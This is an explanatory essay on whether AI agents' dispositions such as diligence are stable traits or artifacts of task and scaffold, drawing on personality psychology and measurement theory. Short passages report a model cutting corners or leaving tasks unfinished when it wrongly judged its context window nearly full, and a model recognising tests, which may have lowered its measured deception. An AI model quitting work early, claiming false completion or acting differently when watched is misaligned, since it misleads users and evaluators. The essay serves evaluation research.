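# Are agentic dispositions in language models stable traits or situational artifacts?

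## What does it mean to say that an AI agent has a disposition?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a command line, and reading the results. People who work with agents often describe them as they would colleagues, calling one careful and saying that another gives up easily. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that users report differences in initiative, caution, wordiness and willingness to push back. Describing an agent this way implies that the tendency belongs to the model and will reappear in the next task. The tendency might instead come from the task, the instructions or the way somebody measured it. Psychologists have long debated the same question about people.

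Suppose two agents are asked to find out why a company's invoices show the wrong tax and to fix the fault. One asks which country's rules apply, corrects the code and runs the tests. When they fail, it reads the error message, fixes another mistake and runs them again until they pass. The other changes the line that looks wrong, says the problem is solved and stops. An observer would call the first agent diligent. Real agents do differ in this way, at least in their first steps. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents how to limit a child's tablet use automatically. Anthropic's Claude asked about the device, while OpenAI's GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking.

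One run is very weak evidence of a disposition, though. The careful agent may have been told to run the tests, and the hasty one may check every figure when the task is a financial report. The difference between them may also have been chance. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know what an agent consists of.

### The parts of an agent

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, which leaves it able to write in the manner of almost any character. Post-training then favours some kinds of answer over others. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), drawing on earlier research, describes this as making one character, the helpful assistant, far more likely to appear without erasing the others. Whoever deploys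 the model usually adds a system prompt, a text placed before each conversation that sets out a role and rules.

The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can lead to quite different runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Habits vary between runs in the same way. An agent that checks its work three times out of four will look careless in a quarter of its runs, and an observer who sees only one of those runs will wrongly conclude that it never checks.

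The scaffold, which many developers call the "harness", is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, carries out its actions and decides when it stops. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including the reasoning, messages, tool calls and results. Because the model and scaffold produce the trajectory together, the trajectory alone does not show which was responsible for what. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* has developers check whether their coding agent asks a clarifying question instead of guessing, and whether it runs the validator before declaring a change complete. A developer whose agent skips the validator can write that check into the scaffold. The trajectories will then look diligent even if the model would not have run the validator unaided.

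### Ability and tendency

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Safety researchers mostly call it a "propensity". It differs from a capability, which *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. For example, a model that knows how to teach someone to build a bioweapon but refuses to do so has the capability without the propensity.

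The two also relate differently to success. More ability seldom hurts, whereas a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned this into mathematics. They began with a standard formula from educational testing, which puts the probability of success at

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness of the transition between failing and passing, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

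P ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ lies between the lower limit b₁ and the upper limit b₂. If b₂ goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for capabilities. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). An agent that is too cautious takes the $10, a reckless one tries for the $500, and only an agent in between picks the best option, the 50% chance of $30.

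Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then pushed models from six families toward one end or the other of several such scales. The strength they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities improved the predictions. So a tendency can be measured and can carry over between tasks. But the experimenters induced these tendencies, so the result leaves open how strong a model's tendencies are without that intervention.

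Diligence means putting in the effort and checking that a task calls for, within one's ability. It has the same kind of upper limit. Song and colleagues point out that a parent who wants a quick answer about the tablet may find the questions an unnecessary delay. Persistence is narrower and means continuing after difficulty or setbacks until the task is complete. An agent can persist without diligence, for example by sending the same failing command forty times. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a model uses its capabilities toward the goal it was given. A weak model that uses all its ability and fails is fully goal-directed, while a strong model that succeeds with half its ability is less so. Applying any of these terms therefore requires some estimate of what the model could have done. An agent that stops because it cannot find the fault differs from one that could find it and stops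 anyway, although the last lines of their trajectories may be identical.

### What has the disposition?

The claim "this agent gives up early" can be about the model's weights, the persona (the character the model presents), or the whole system a customer buys, which is the model plus its scaffold. The weights stay the same in every conversation until the developer trains a new version. Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions that one can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits.

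Philosophers have proposed further candidates, mostly because they want to know where a mind would be if there were one. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. That may well be right about conversation partners, but it is of little use to someone choosing a model for next month's work, because that entity is tied to a single thread. A thing can also have dispositions without having a mind, as glass does.

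Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025, shows why it matters what we attribute a disposition to. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that researchers at the AI company Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that its window was nearly full. It consistently underestimated how much room was left, and often there was plenty. Cognition switched on a version with a one-million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. With so much apparent room, the model worked normally again.

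Engineers at Anthropic saw the same habit, which they call "context anxiety", while building a scaffold for long programming jobs. Summarising the earlier part of the conversation did not stop it, but clearing the context window and starting a fresh agent with a written handoff from the previous one worked. The habit had largely gone in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, so they removed the resets.

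The weights of Sonnet 4.5 had a disposition to stop early when space seemed to be running out, but the system of Sonnet 4.5 plus resets did not. Neither the resets nor the switch to Opus 4.5 gave the model a new persona, so persona does not explain the difference, though a system prompt that cast the model as a contractor in a hurry could presumably bring early stopping back. With Opus 4.5, the model itself changed. A user who saw only the finished product might not have noticed when Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5, because the scaffold had already prevented early stopping.

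### Why "it depends" is no refutation

Early stopping can still be a disposition even though it came and went with the size of the window, because dispositions are conditional. In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis (1997) describes objects and people in the same way. A fragile thing is one that would break if struck, and an irascible man is one who would become angry if provoked. A glass is fragile even while it stands undisturbed on a shelf for fifty years.

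Lewis sets out this simple analysis to attack it, and the counterexamples fit agents surprisingly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass that does not break when struck because packing material masks its fragility. It also describes a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but mimics fragility, because a man who hates the sound of styrofoam would rush over and tear it up if something struck it. Resets in a scaffold similarly mask a model's tendency to stop early, and a scaffold that forces a test run before every "done" can make a careless model mimic a diligent one.

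Philosophers disagree about whether the packed glass is still disposed to break. Some hold that it is disposed only to break when struck without the packing. Lewis argues against this kind of response by imagining a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line, ready to make it unbreakable the moment anything hits it. He argues that this glass must have the same dispositions as its unprotected neighbours because it is an exact duplicate of them, and that the protection comes from the sorcerer. With AI agents, there is less need to take sides as long as we say whether we are describing the weights or the whole system. Two copies of the same weights are duplicates in Lewis's sense even if they run in different scaffolds, although the systems as a whole are not.

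Dispositions also come in degrees. In a proposal discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggest that one thing is more disposed than another to break when struck if it would break in a larger share of the cases in which it is struck. This suits agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run. The standard difficulty is that nobody has a principled way to count or weight the cases. This is a practical problem for testing agents too, because a model's rate of early stopping depends on which tasks the tester included.

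If every failed prediction can be explained by adding another condition, the claim amounts to "the agent is diligent except when it isn't", which no observation could contradict. Context anxiety avoids this problem because its condition was specific and Cognition could manipulate it. When Cognition changed how much room the model appeared to have left in its context window, the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

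### Two predictions

The trait and artifact views are easiest to compare by the predictions that follow from them. If a disposition is a stable trait, knowing which model is running helps to predict what an agent will do in a new situation. Suppose one model runs the tests in nine coding jobs out of ten and another in four out of ten, both under the same scaffold. On the trait view, the first model should also check its work more often in spreadsheet tasks, under another company's scaffold and a different system prompt, even if both rates change. On the artifact view, the original set-up produced the gap, so knowing the model no longer helps once the task, prompt and scaffold change. Which view is right may differ from one disposition to another.

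*EigenBench* (2025) tested five models with each of five system prompts, one neutral and the others utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate, and scored all 25 combinations for value alignment. The prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. *EigenBench* treats the 21% as evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts, while a defender of the artifact view would emphasize the 79%. Both figures depend on which prompts and models were tested. The prompt's share would have been close to zero with five nearly identical prompts, as would the model's share with five versions of one model. The scores also concern values, so they are weak evidence about whether a disposition persists through a long task with tools.

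Zhao and colleagues use "trait" to mean something that recurs across tasks and distinguishes one agent from another. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) lists nine agentic dispositions, including goal-oriented, adaptable and resourceful, and notes that they closely match the qualities developers train for. If training makes every model goal-oriented, that disposition may be stable across tasks but no help in choosing between models.

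Users who pick an agent by its reputation assume that its dispositions are stable traits. Developers assume the same when they write down an intended character and expect it to hold in conversations they will never see, as Anthropic does in the constitution that guides Claude's post-training. Evaluators rely on this assumption most. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify two assumptions behind the use of short written scenarios to judge safety: that a model's answers predict its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour in one real situation predicts its behaviour in another. The European Union's code of practice now relies on tendencies too. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, it requires providers of AI models to examine propensities as well as capabilities when they look for sources of systemic risk.

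A test is itself a situation, and models can recognise that they are being tested. Nolan reports that Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of doing so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that examined the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

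## What did psychologists learn from the same dispute about people?

Evaluators of AI agents assume that behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in another. Psychologists once made the same assumption about people. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested it by giving schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in settings that included classroom tests, games and homework. If honesty is a trait, children who cheat on tests should also cheat at games, but Hartshorne and May found only a weak link between the two.

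Psychologists express such a link as a correlation, a number between −1 and +1. At +1, you can work out exactly where someone stands on one measure from where they stand on the other, while at 0 knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Walter Mischel reviewed the honesty research and several similar studies in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reports that the correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another were consistently no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4.

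### Mischel's ceiling

Questionnaires did no better. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) quotes the passage in which Mischel coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding when they compared a questionnaire score with something measured by other means. Richard Nisbett raised the upper limit to 0.40 in 1980. The weakness of questionnaires is a separate problem from the inconsistency of behaviour, because people whose behaviour never varied could still describe themselves inaccurately. Psychologists often conflated the two problems during the debate.

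A correlation of 0.30 means that differences on one measure account for 9% of the variance in the other (0.30 squared). W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from Funder's textbook, reports that critics of traits, known as situationists, concluded from such figures that situations matter more than personality and that everyday judgements of character are largely mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes that Mischel complained in 1973 that readers had wrongly taken his book to imply that people show no consistencies.

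The situationists' conclusion does not follow, because the other 91% includes chance, measurement error and everything else about the person that nobody measured, as well as the effect of the situation. Finding out how much situations explain requires measuring their effect too. Funder and Daniel Ozer did so in 1983 by converting the results of classic experiments into correlations. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, many people obeyed an order to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Obedience correlated at 0.36 with how close the person giving the orders stood, and at 0.42 with how isolated the victim was. In other experiments, helping someone correlated at −0.39 with being in a hurry, and at −0.38 with the number of bystanders.

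So the most famous demonstrations of the power of situations produced correlations of about the size that was supposed to discredit traits. Ordinary experiments in social psychology produce smaller ones, averaging 0.21 in a large review cited in W. W. Norton's chapter. These comparisons have the same weakness as the percentages in *EigenBench*, because the results depend on the conditions tested. A greater hurry, for example, would presumably have had a larger effect. But the comparisons do refute the argument that traits must be unimportant because 0.40 is a small correlation. At 0.40, a predictor choosing between two equally common outcomes would be right about 70% of the time.

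### What averaging rescues

In 1979, Seymour Epstein responded by averaging people's behavior over many occasions instead of trying to predict single acts. What someone does at one moment depends on mood, luck and details of the occasion. These influences tend to cancel out in the average, leaving the person's usual level of the behavior.

The mathematics is much older than the debate. Suppose each score is the sum of a person's stable level and a fluctuation that is independent from one occasion to the next, and set the total variance at 1. If two single occasions correlate at r, the stable levels account for r of the variance and the fluctuations for 1 − r. Averaging over k occasions leaves the stable part alone and divides the variance of the fluctuations by k. The correlation between two such averages is therefore

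r_k = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.30 and ten occasions, it gives 10 × 0.30 / (1 + 9 × 0.30) = 0.81. Five occasions would give 0.68, and fifty would give 0.96. Children who look inconsistent from day to day can therefore differ very reliably from one another when their behavior is averaged over a school year.

A manager might want to know which of two employees is more careful. If carefulness follows a bell curve, the one who is more careful on one occasion will also be more careful on the next about 60% of the time. The employee with the higher average over ten occasions will also have the higher average over the next ten about 80% of the time.

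Single acts remain hard to predict. In the example, a ten-occasion average correlates with the next single act at only 0.49. Even a perfectly known long-run average would correlate at only √0.30, or about 0.55, because the rest of the variance is specific to each occasion. Similarly, knowing that an agent usually runs the tests doesn't establish whether it ran them last night before changing the billing system.

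Averaging also works only if the correlation between single occasions is above zero to begin with, and it matters what the occasions are. Ten arithmetic tests give a good estimate of how honest a child is in arithmetic tests. Whatever is peculiar to that child in that setting is present all ten times, so it does not cancel out. The resulting correlation would show stability over time and could be very high even if the child cheated at every game. A claim about honesty in general requires an average over different situations. (Generalizability theory, a later extension of these methods, estimates the two kinds of variation separately.)

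### Stable patterns of change

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accepted that people differ reliably in their average behavior but objected to treating the remaining variation as error. They wrote that it is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but that meteorologists who studied only such averages would give up on forecasting the weather more precisely.

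Their main evidence came from a residential summer camp, where researchers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. Earlier studies had mostly defined a situation by its place or activity, such as the dining hall or the playground. The researchers instead began by asking children and staff to describe other children, and noted any conditions in the descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". They then chose five situations: another child teases or threatens the child, an adult gives a warning, an adult gives a time-out, another child makes a friendly approach, and an adult gives praise.

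For each situation, the researchers scored each child's behaviour relative to the average for all the children, which removed the effect the situation had on everyone. If a trait is only an average level, the remaining ups and downs in a child's scores are noise, and a pattern found in one half of the observations should not reappear in the other half.

For many children the pattern did return. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. A second child was most aggressive in response to friendliness. The average correlation between a child's two patterns was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. Mischel and Shoda call such a pattern an if-then profile: if A happens she does X, but if B happens she does Y. They explain it by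 proposing that features of a situation activate a person's expectations, feelings and goals, and that the connections among these stay the same while the behaviour changes.

They also reanalysed observations of conscientious behaviour among 63 college students. Students who saw themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than those who did not. But the stability of their if-then profiles had an average correlation near 0.5, while the other students' profiles were barely stable. People who feel they have a steady character may be right in a way that the older studies could not detect.

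Funder questions how much profiles add. In a 2008 study by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff, people's average levels had a stability of around 0.80, but their profiles had a stability of only about 0.30, the same as Mischel's ceiling. One reason is that a profile is what remains after subtracting the average, and error makes up a larger share of that remainder. Funder also asks where to stop splitting traits. Mary is dominant at work but not at home, and at home she gives way about dinner but not about money. Each new condition makes the prediction more accurate but explains less, until the explanation is just that "she is dominant in business meetings because she tends to be dominant in business meetings".

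### Traits as distributions

Fleeson measured how much people's behaviour varies in daily life. Participants in such studies carry a handheld device for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day, on a scale from 1 to 7, for five broad traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than average behaviour varied from person to person. Behaviour varied as much as emotion, which most people think of as a passing state. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another.

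The Spearman-Brown formula shows that these findings are compatible. If single ratings correlated at 0.30, weekly averages of five ratings a day would correlate at 0.94. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states, with a centre and a spread. This view supports the situationists on single moments and the trait psychologists on averages. An extraverted person and a quiet person can each be silent or talkative at a given moment, but their distributions have different centres.

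Participants rated themselves, so a habit of giving high ratings would recur in both weeks and could inflate the figure of 0.9. Fleeson notes that other researchers found similar results with various measures of behaviour, which answers that worry. But most people also have the same job, family and friends in both weeks, which may explain some of the stability.

Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole trait theory*, added an explanation to this description. They define a whole trait as the distribution together with the mechanisms that produce it, which they think are social and cognitive. Their theory is close to Mischel and Shoda's, which also explains behaviour through beliefs and goals. Researchers have since applied Whole Trait Theory to language models. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* acknowledges that researchers still debate what an average of momentary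 states captures.

Some people's behaviour is reliably more variable than others'. Whether a person is equally variable in every situation seems to depend on the trait. In a master's thesis, *Consistent Across Situations?*, Xi (2023) found that a person's steadiness was similar across situations for extraverted and neurotic behaviour, but not for agreeable or conscientious behaviour. Conscientiousness is the human trait closest to diligence, so this is a mild warning against expecting an agent that checks its work steadily in one kind of task to be as steady in others.

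### Three meanings of "consistent"

Psychologists disagreed partly because "consistent" can mean that behavior stays at the same level, that individuals keep the same rank order, or that an if-then profile repeats. The invented figures below show the share of runs in which each of three agents checks its work before finishing. Each cell gives the rate for one month, then for the next.

| | Coding | Spreadsheets | Web research |
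|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60%, 61% | 60%, 59% | 60%, 60% |
| Agent B | 95%, 94% | 85%, 86% | 70%, 71% |
| Agent C | 20%, 21% | 90%, 89% | 40%, 41% |

Agent A checks about 60% of the time on every task. Agent B's rate varies by task but is always higher than A's. A and B therefore show rank-order consistency, which means that models keep their order on a behaviour even if all their rates shift. Agent C checks the least in coding and the most in spreadsheets, and its rate changes enormously between tasks. The same pattern returns a month later, however, so its if-then profile is stable.

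Anyone with the table could predict the second month's rates to within one percentage point. But across the three agents, the first month's rates for coding and spreadsheets correlate at about −0.2, and a researcher who saw only that number would conclude that checking is not a trait. The averages would also mislead a customer, because C has the lowest average, 50%, but is the best choice for spreadsheets.

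When psychologists call behaviour consistent, they usually mean that people keep the same rank order from one situation to another. W. W. Norton's chapter gives the example that almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the queue too. Fleeson concludes nearly the opposite from correlations of 0.3 to 0.4, writing that the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Fleeson's conclusion fits these correlations better when the group is large. Of any two guests, the one who talks more at the party has roughly a 60% chance of talking more in the queue, but in a group of thirty, someone other than the party's most talkative guest will usually talk the most in the queue.

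Sometimes the absolute level of a trait matters more than rank order. If someone needs an agent that never deletes a customer's files, the most careful of five reckless agents would still be a bad choice.

### Situationism in philosophy

Around the turn of the century, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used this research to argue against theories of ethics that rely on virtues such as compassion. They argued that a compassionate person should help in many kinds of situation, yet small changes in the situation have a large effect on whether people help. In one experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Harman and Doris concluded that most people lack "global" traits, which would appear across widely differing situations. Critics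 reply that the experiments are artificial and that virtue ethics does not require virtue to be common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an analysis of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression, in which at least one bystander intervened in 91% of cases. The helping experiment also observed each participant only once, so it cannot show whether those who helped would have done so elsewhere. The argument against global traits does not rule out narrower ones. Doris accepts "local" traits, which are tied to a particular kind of situation, such as sailing in rough weather, an example given in Webber's *Virtue, Character and Situation* (2006). Traits this narrow may be enough for a company whose agent only reconciles invoices.

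### Where models differ from people

A psychologist cannot repeat a test on a child under identical conditions, because the child remembers the first test when taking the second. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) mentions this problem in its human comparison group, who took two versions of each test in one session. An agent starts afresh unless its scaffold saves something from the previous run, so a developer can repeat the same task thousands of times. If single runs correlate at 0.30, averages over a thousand runs would correlate at 0.998, and chance would no longer obscure how the agent behaves on that task. But it is easy to mistake this stability on one task for consistency across tasks. Like a thousand arithmetic tests, a thousand runs of one coding task cover only one kind of situation, and they don't show what the agent does with spreadsheets.

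An experimenter can also give every agent the same files, instructions and tools, then change one thing at a time. Fleeson's participants were living their own lives, so their situations differed. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), which applies Funder's scheme of persons, situations and behaviours to language models, uses this control to compare behaviour in matched situations.

Agents' situations match most closely at the first step. After that, each agent partly creates its own situation, as Mischel and Shoda observed of people. If one agent deletes a configuration file at step three, it faces a different task at step four. It is also not always obvious which features of a situation to match. Claude Sonnet 4.5's early stopping was set off by its own estimate of the room left in its context window, so an experimenter who recorded only the actual room left would have missed the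 cause. Sorting an agent's situations into "coding" and "spreadsheets" may be as crude as sorting those of the children at the camp into "dining hall" and "playground".

The number of available models is a harder limit. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) ran 25 models from 17 developers 30 times each, but rightly counted them as only 25 individuals because repeated runs of one model are not independent. A sample that small gives very imprecise estimates. With 25 independent individuals, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.11 to 0.62, a range that could support either side of the debate about people.

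The same study applied factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, to 240 questions. It searched for the groups in the first 15 runs and checked them in the other 15. Both halves contain the same 25 models, so agreement between them is evidence that the measurement repeats, but not that other models would show the same groups. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* argues that factor analysis should not be used on language models at all because its assumptions do not hold for them. Part of the difficulty is that statistical inference normally treats the individuals in a study as a sample from a population. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) questions whether language models form such a population, because developers release only those that do well in internal tests and the set of released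 models changes quickly.

Models are also related to each other. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a family as models that typically have similar pre-training procedures, data sources and designs. Twenty-five models from five families of five, with scores correlated at 0.5 within each family, would provide about as much information about the average model as eight unrelated models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture.

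Models from different developers are not independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found that the errors of each pair correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Likely reasons include overlapping training data and similar post-training. The answers to some questions may also have leaked into the training data.

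*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Mistakes are not dispositions, and diligence may not converge in the same way. If it does, rank-order consistency will fall even though no model has become less steady. For example, if the spread of the models' stable levels halves and their fluctuations stay the same, the earlier correlation of 0.30 drops to 0.10. That drop would reflect smaller differences between the models, not a stronger influence of the situation.

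## What must a measurement show before it supports a trait claim?

Suppose a tester gives ten models the same coding job a hundred times each, counts how often each model runs the tests before saying the job is finished, and publishes the percentages as diligence scores. With that many runs, a large gap between two models is not luck. But to call the higher-scoring model more diligent, the tester also has to rule out other errors, and these requirements follow a rough order, from less to more demanding.

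| What the tester must show | Error this rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Repeating the same task gives nearly the same scores | The gap was chance |
| 2. Models keep their order on other kinds of task | The habit belongs to one kind of task |
| 3. Models differ by more than the error in their scores | All the models behave alike, so the score cannot tell them apart |
| 4. Different methods of measuring diligence agree, and the scores differ from those for other traits | The score reflects the method, or some other property |
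| 5. The scores predict behaviour outside the test | The behaviour appears only in tests |

A habit can fail one of these requirements without being an artifact. A stable if-then profile, in which a model behaves differently across situations but consistently within each one, may fail the second requirement but still support a narrower claim. A dependable habit that every model shares fails the third.

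### How much of a score belongs to the model

The Spearman-Brown formula, which shows how averaging reduces chance error, treats all kinds of error alike. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and 1970s to separate the different kinds. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes their starting point: people who use a test score almost never care about the particular questions, examiner or day. They want the average a person would get over all the questions, examiners and days they would have accepted, and they treat the score they have as that average. How safe this is depends on which conditions they would have accepted.

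Shavelson and Webb illustrate the theory with a study in which two interviewers each spoke to twenty survivors of a disaster and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The reliability of the scores was 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 with two of each. The ranking of survivors by anxiety depended heavily on the interviewer and only slightly on the rater. Based on the published figures, adding a third rater would have raised the reliability from 0.56 to 0.59, while adding a third interviewer instead would have raised it to 0.65.

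With agents, tasks and scaffolds take the place of raters and interviewers. The following figures are invented. A tester measures how often models check their work across many tasks and scaffolds, and finds that lasting differences between models account for 0.20 of the total variance. Changes in the models' order from task to task (the model-by-task share) account for 0.15, and changes in their order from scaffold to scaffold (the model-by-scaffold share) for 0.10. A residual of 0.20 is mostly chance. The remaining 0.35 comes from tasks and scaffolds that raise or lower every model's rate equally, which leaves the order alone. If each model does t tasks in each of s scaffolds, once each, the generalizability coefficient is

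G = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15/t + 0.10/s + 0.20/(t × s)).

G runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them, excluding effects that all the models share.

| Design | Runs per model | G |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one scaffold | 1 | 0.31 |
| Ten tasks, one scaffold | 10 | 0.60 |
| Fifty tasks, one scaffold | 50 | 0.65 |
| Ten tasks, five scaffolds | 50 | 0.84 |

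The last two designs need the same number of runs, but spreading the runs over five scaffolds gives a much higher G. With a single scaffold, adding tasks does not reduce the 0.10 in the denominator, so G cannot exceed 0.20/(0.20 + 0.10), or 0.67. Starting from 0.31, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.82 for ten tasks, which is above this limit, because it treats all the error as shrinking when tasks are added. If the tester uses only one task in one scaffold, G cannot exceed 0.44, however often the tester repeats it.

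What counts as error depends on the claim. A company that will only ever use one scaffold can count the model's fit with that scaffold as part of what it is buying. The coefficient for ten runs then rises from 0.60 to 0.30/0.335, or 0.90. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, works through a similar case with essay tests, where keeping the same essay questions raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88, but the tester can no longer conclude anything about other questions. If the claim is about an absolute level, such as "this agent checks at least 95% of the time", the 0.35 that affects all models equally also counts as error, and the coefficient for a single run falls to 0.20.

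The reliability of published rankings of real agents depends on whether the claim is about complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, or about the underlying models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 22 benchmarks and found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Most of the benchmarks it describes in detail used only two scaffolds, and adding any number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. These scores record whether agents succeeded, so they mostly concern ability. Habits of work could depend on the scaffold more or less than success does.

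*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) comes closer to dispositions. It compared models on four safety benchmarks in four scaffolds and found a coefficient of 0.25 for the five models with complete results. About 59% of the variance came from models changing rank between benchmarks. Using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the projected coefficient to only 0.51. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show that safety is not a trait but is a good reason to distrust safety rankings based on a few benchmarks.

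### Whether the score measures diligence

A high coefficient shows that something about the model persists, but not what it is. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after its construct validity. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain that this is harder to establish than successful prediction. An employer does not care whether applicants can arrange blocks, as long as the block test picks out good workers. But properties such as anxiety have no agreed standard to check a test against. The tester has to work out what else should be true if the test measures anxiety, then check whether those things are true. Cronbach and Meehl call these expected relationships a "nomological network".

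"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If the scores also agree with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and are unrelated to the students' career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

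A diligence score for agents could face similar checks. A higher score should go with fewer undetected mistakes in the finished work, and the score should not depend on how wordy the agent's reports are. People also have to agree on what "diligence" means. Cronbach and Meehl point out that evidence about aggressiveness will not persuade both someone who takes the word to mean open assault and someone who includes repressed hostility. Similarly, two developers will draw opposite conclusions from the same trajectories if one regards clarifying questions as diligence and the other regards them as delay.

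The format of a test can also produce much of the pattern in its scores. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) therefore proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Very different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity). They should also agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when the measures of different traits share a method (discriminant validity).

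Their review of published data is discouraging. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13, and the two measures of honesty at 0.12. The word test's courtesy score correlated slightly more strongly with the ratings of honesty, at 0.14, than with the ratings of courtesy. The ratings were reliable, at 0.80 or above, so anyone who looked only at them would have thought the measurement had succeeded.

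The same comparison works for agents. Suppose a tester scores diligence and caution from a questionnaire, then again from trajectories. If the two questionnaire scores correlate at 0.7, but the questionnaire and trajectory scores for diligence correlate at only 0.1, the questionnaire scores probably reflect a way of answering, such as response bias. Trajectory scores for different traits can also correlate because they share a method, especially if one language model grades every run for both traits. Campbell and Fiske mention a halo effect that E. L. Thorndike noticed in 1920, when ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at an implausible 0.63. Similarly, a well-presented report might raise the scores an automated grader gives an agent on every trait.

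Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think researchers should study how a property produces test scores rather than study such correlations, because, in their view, a test is valid if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury expand. *Rethinking Psychological Measurement Validity* builds on their view and adds that the causal effect must be strong enough.

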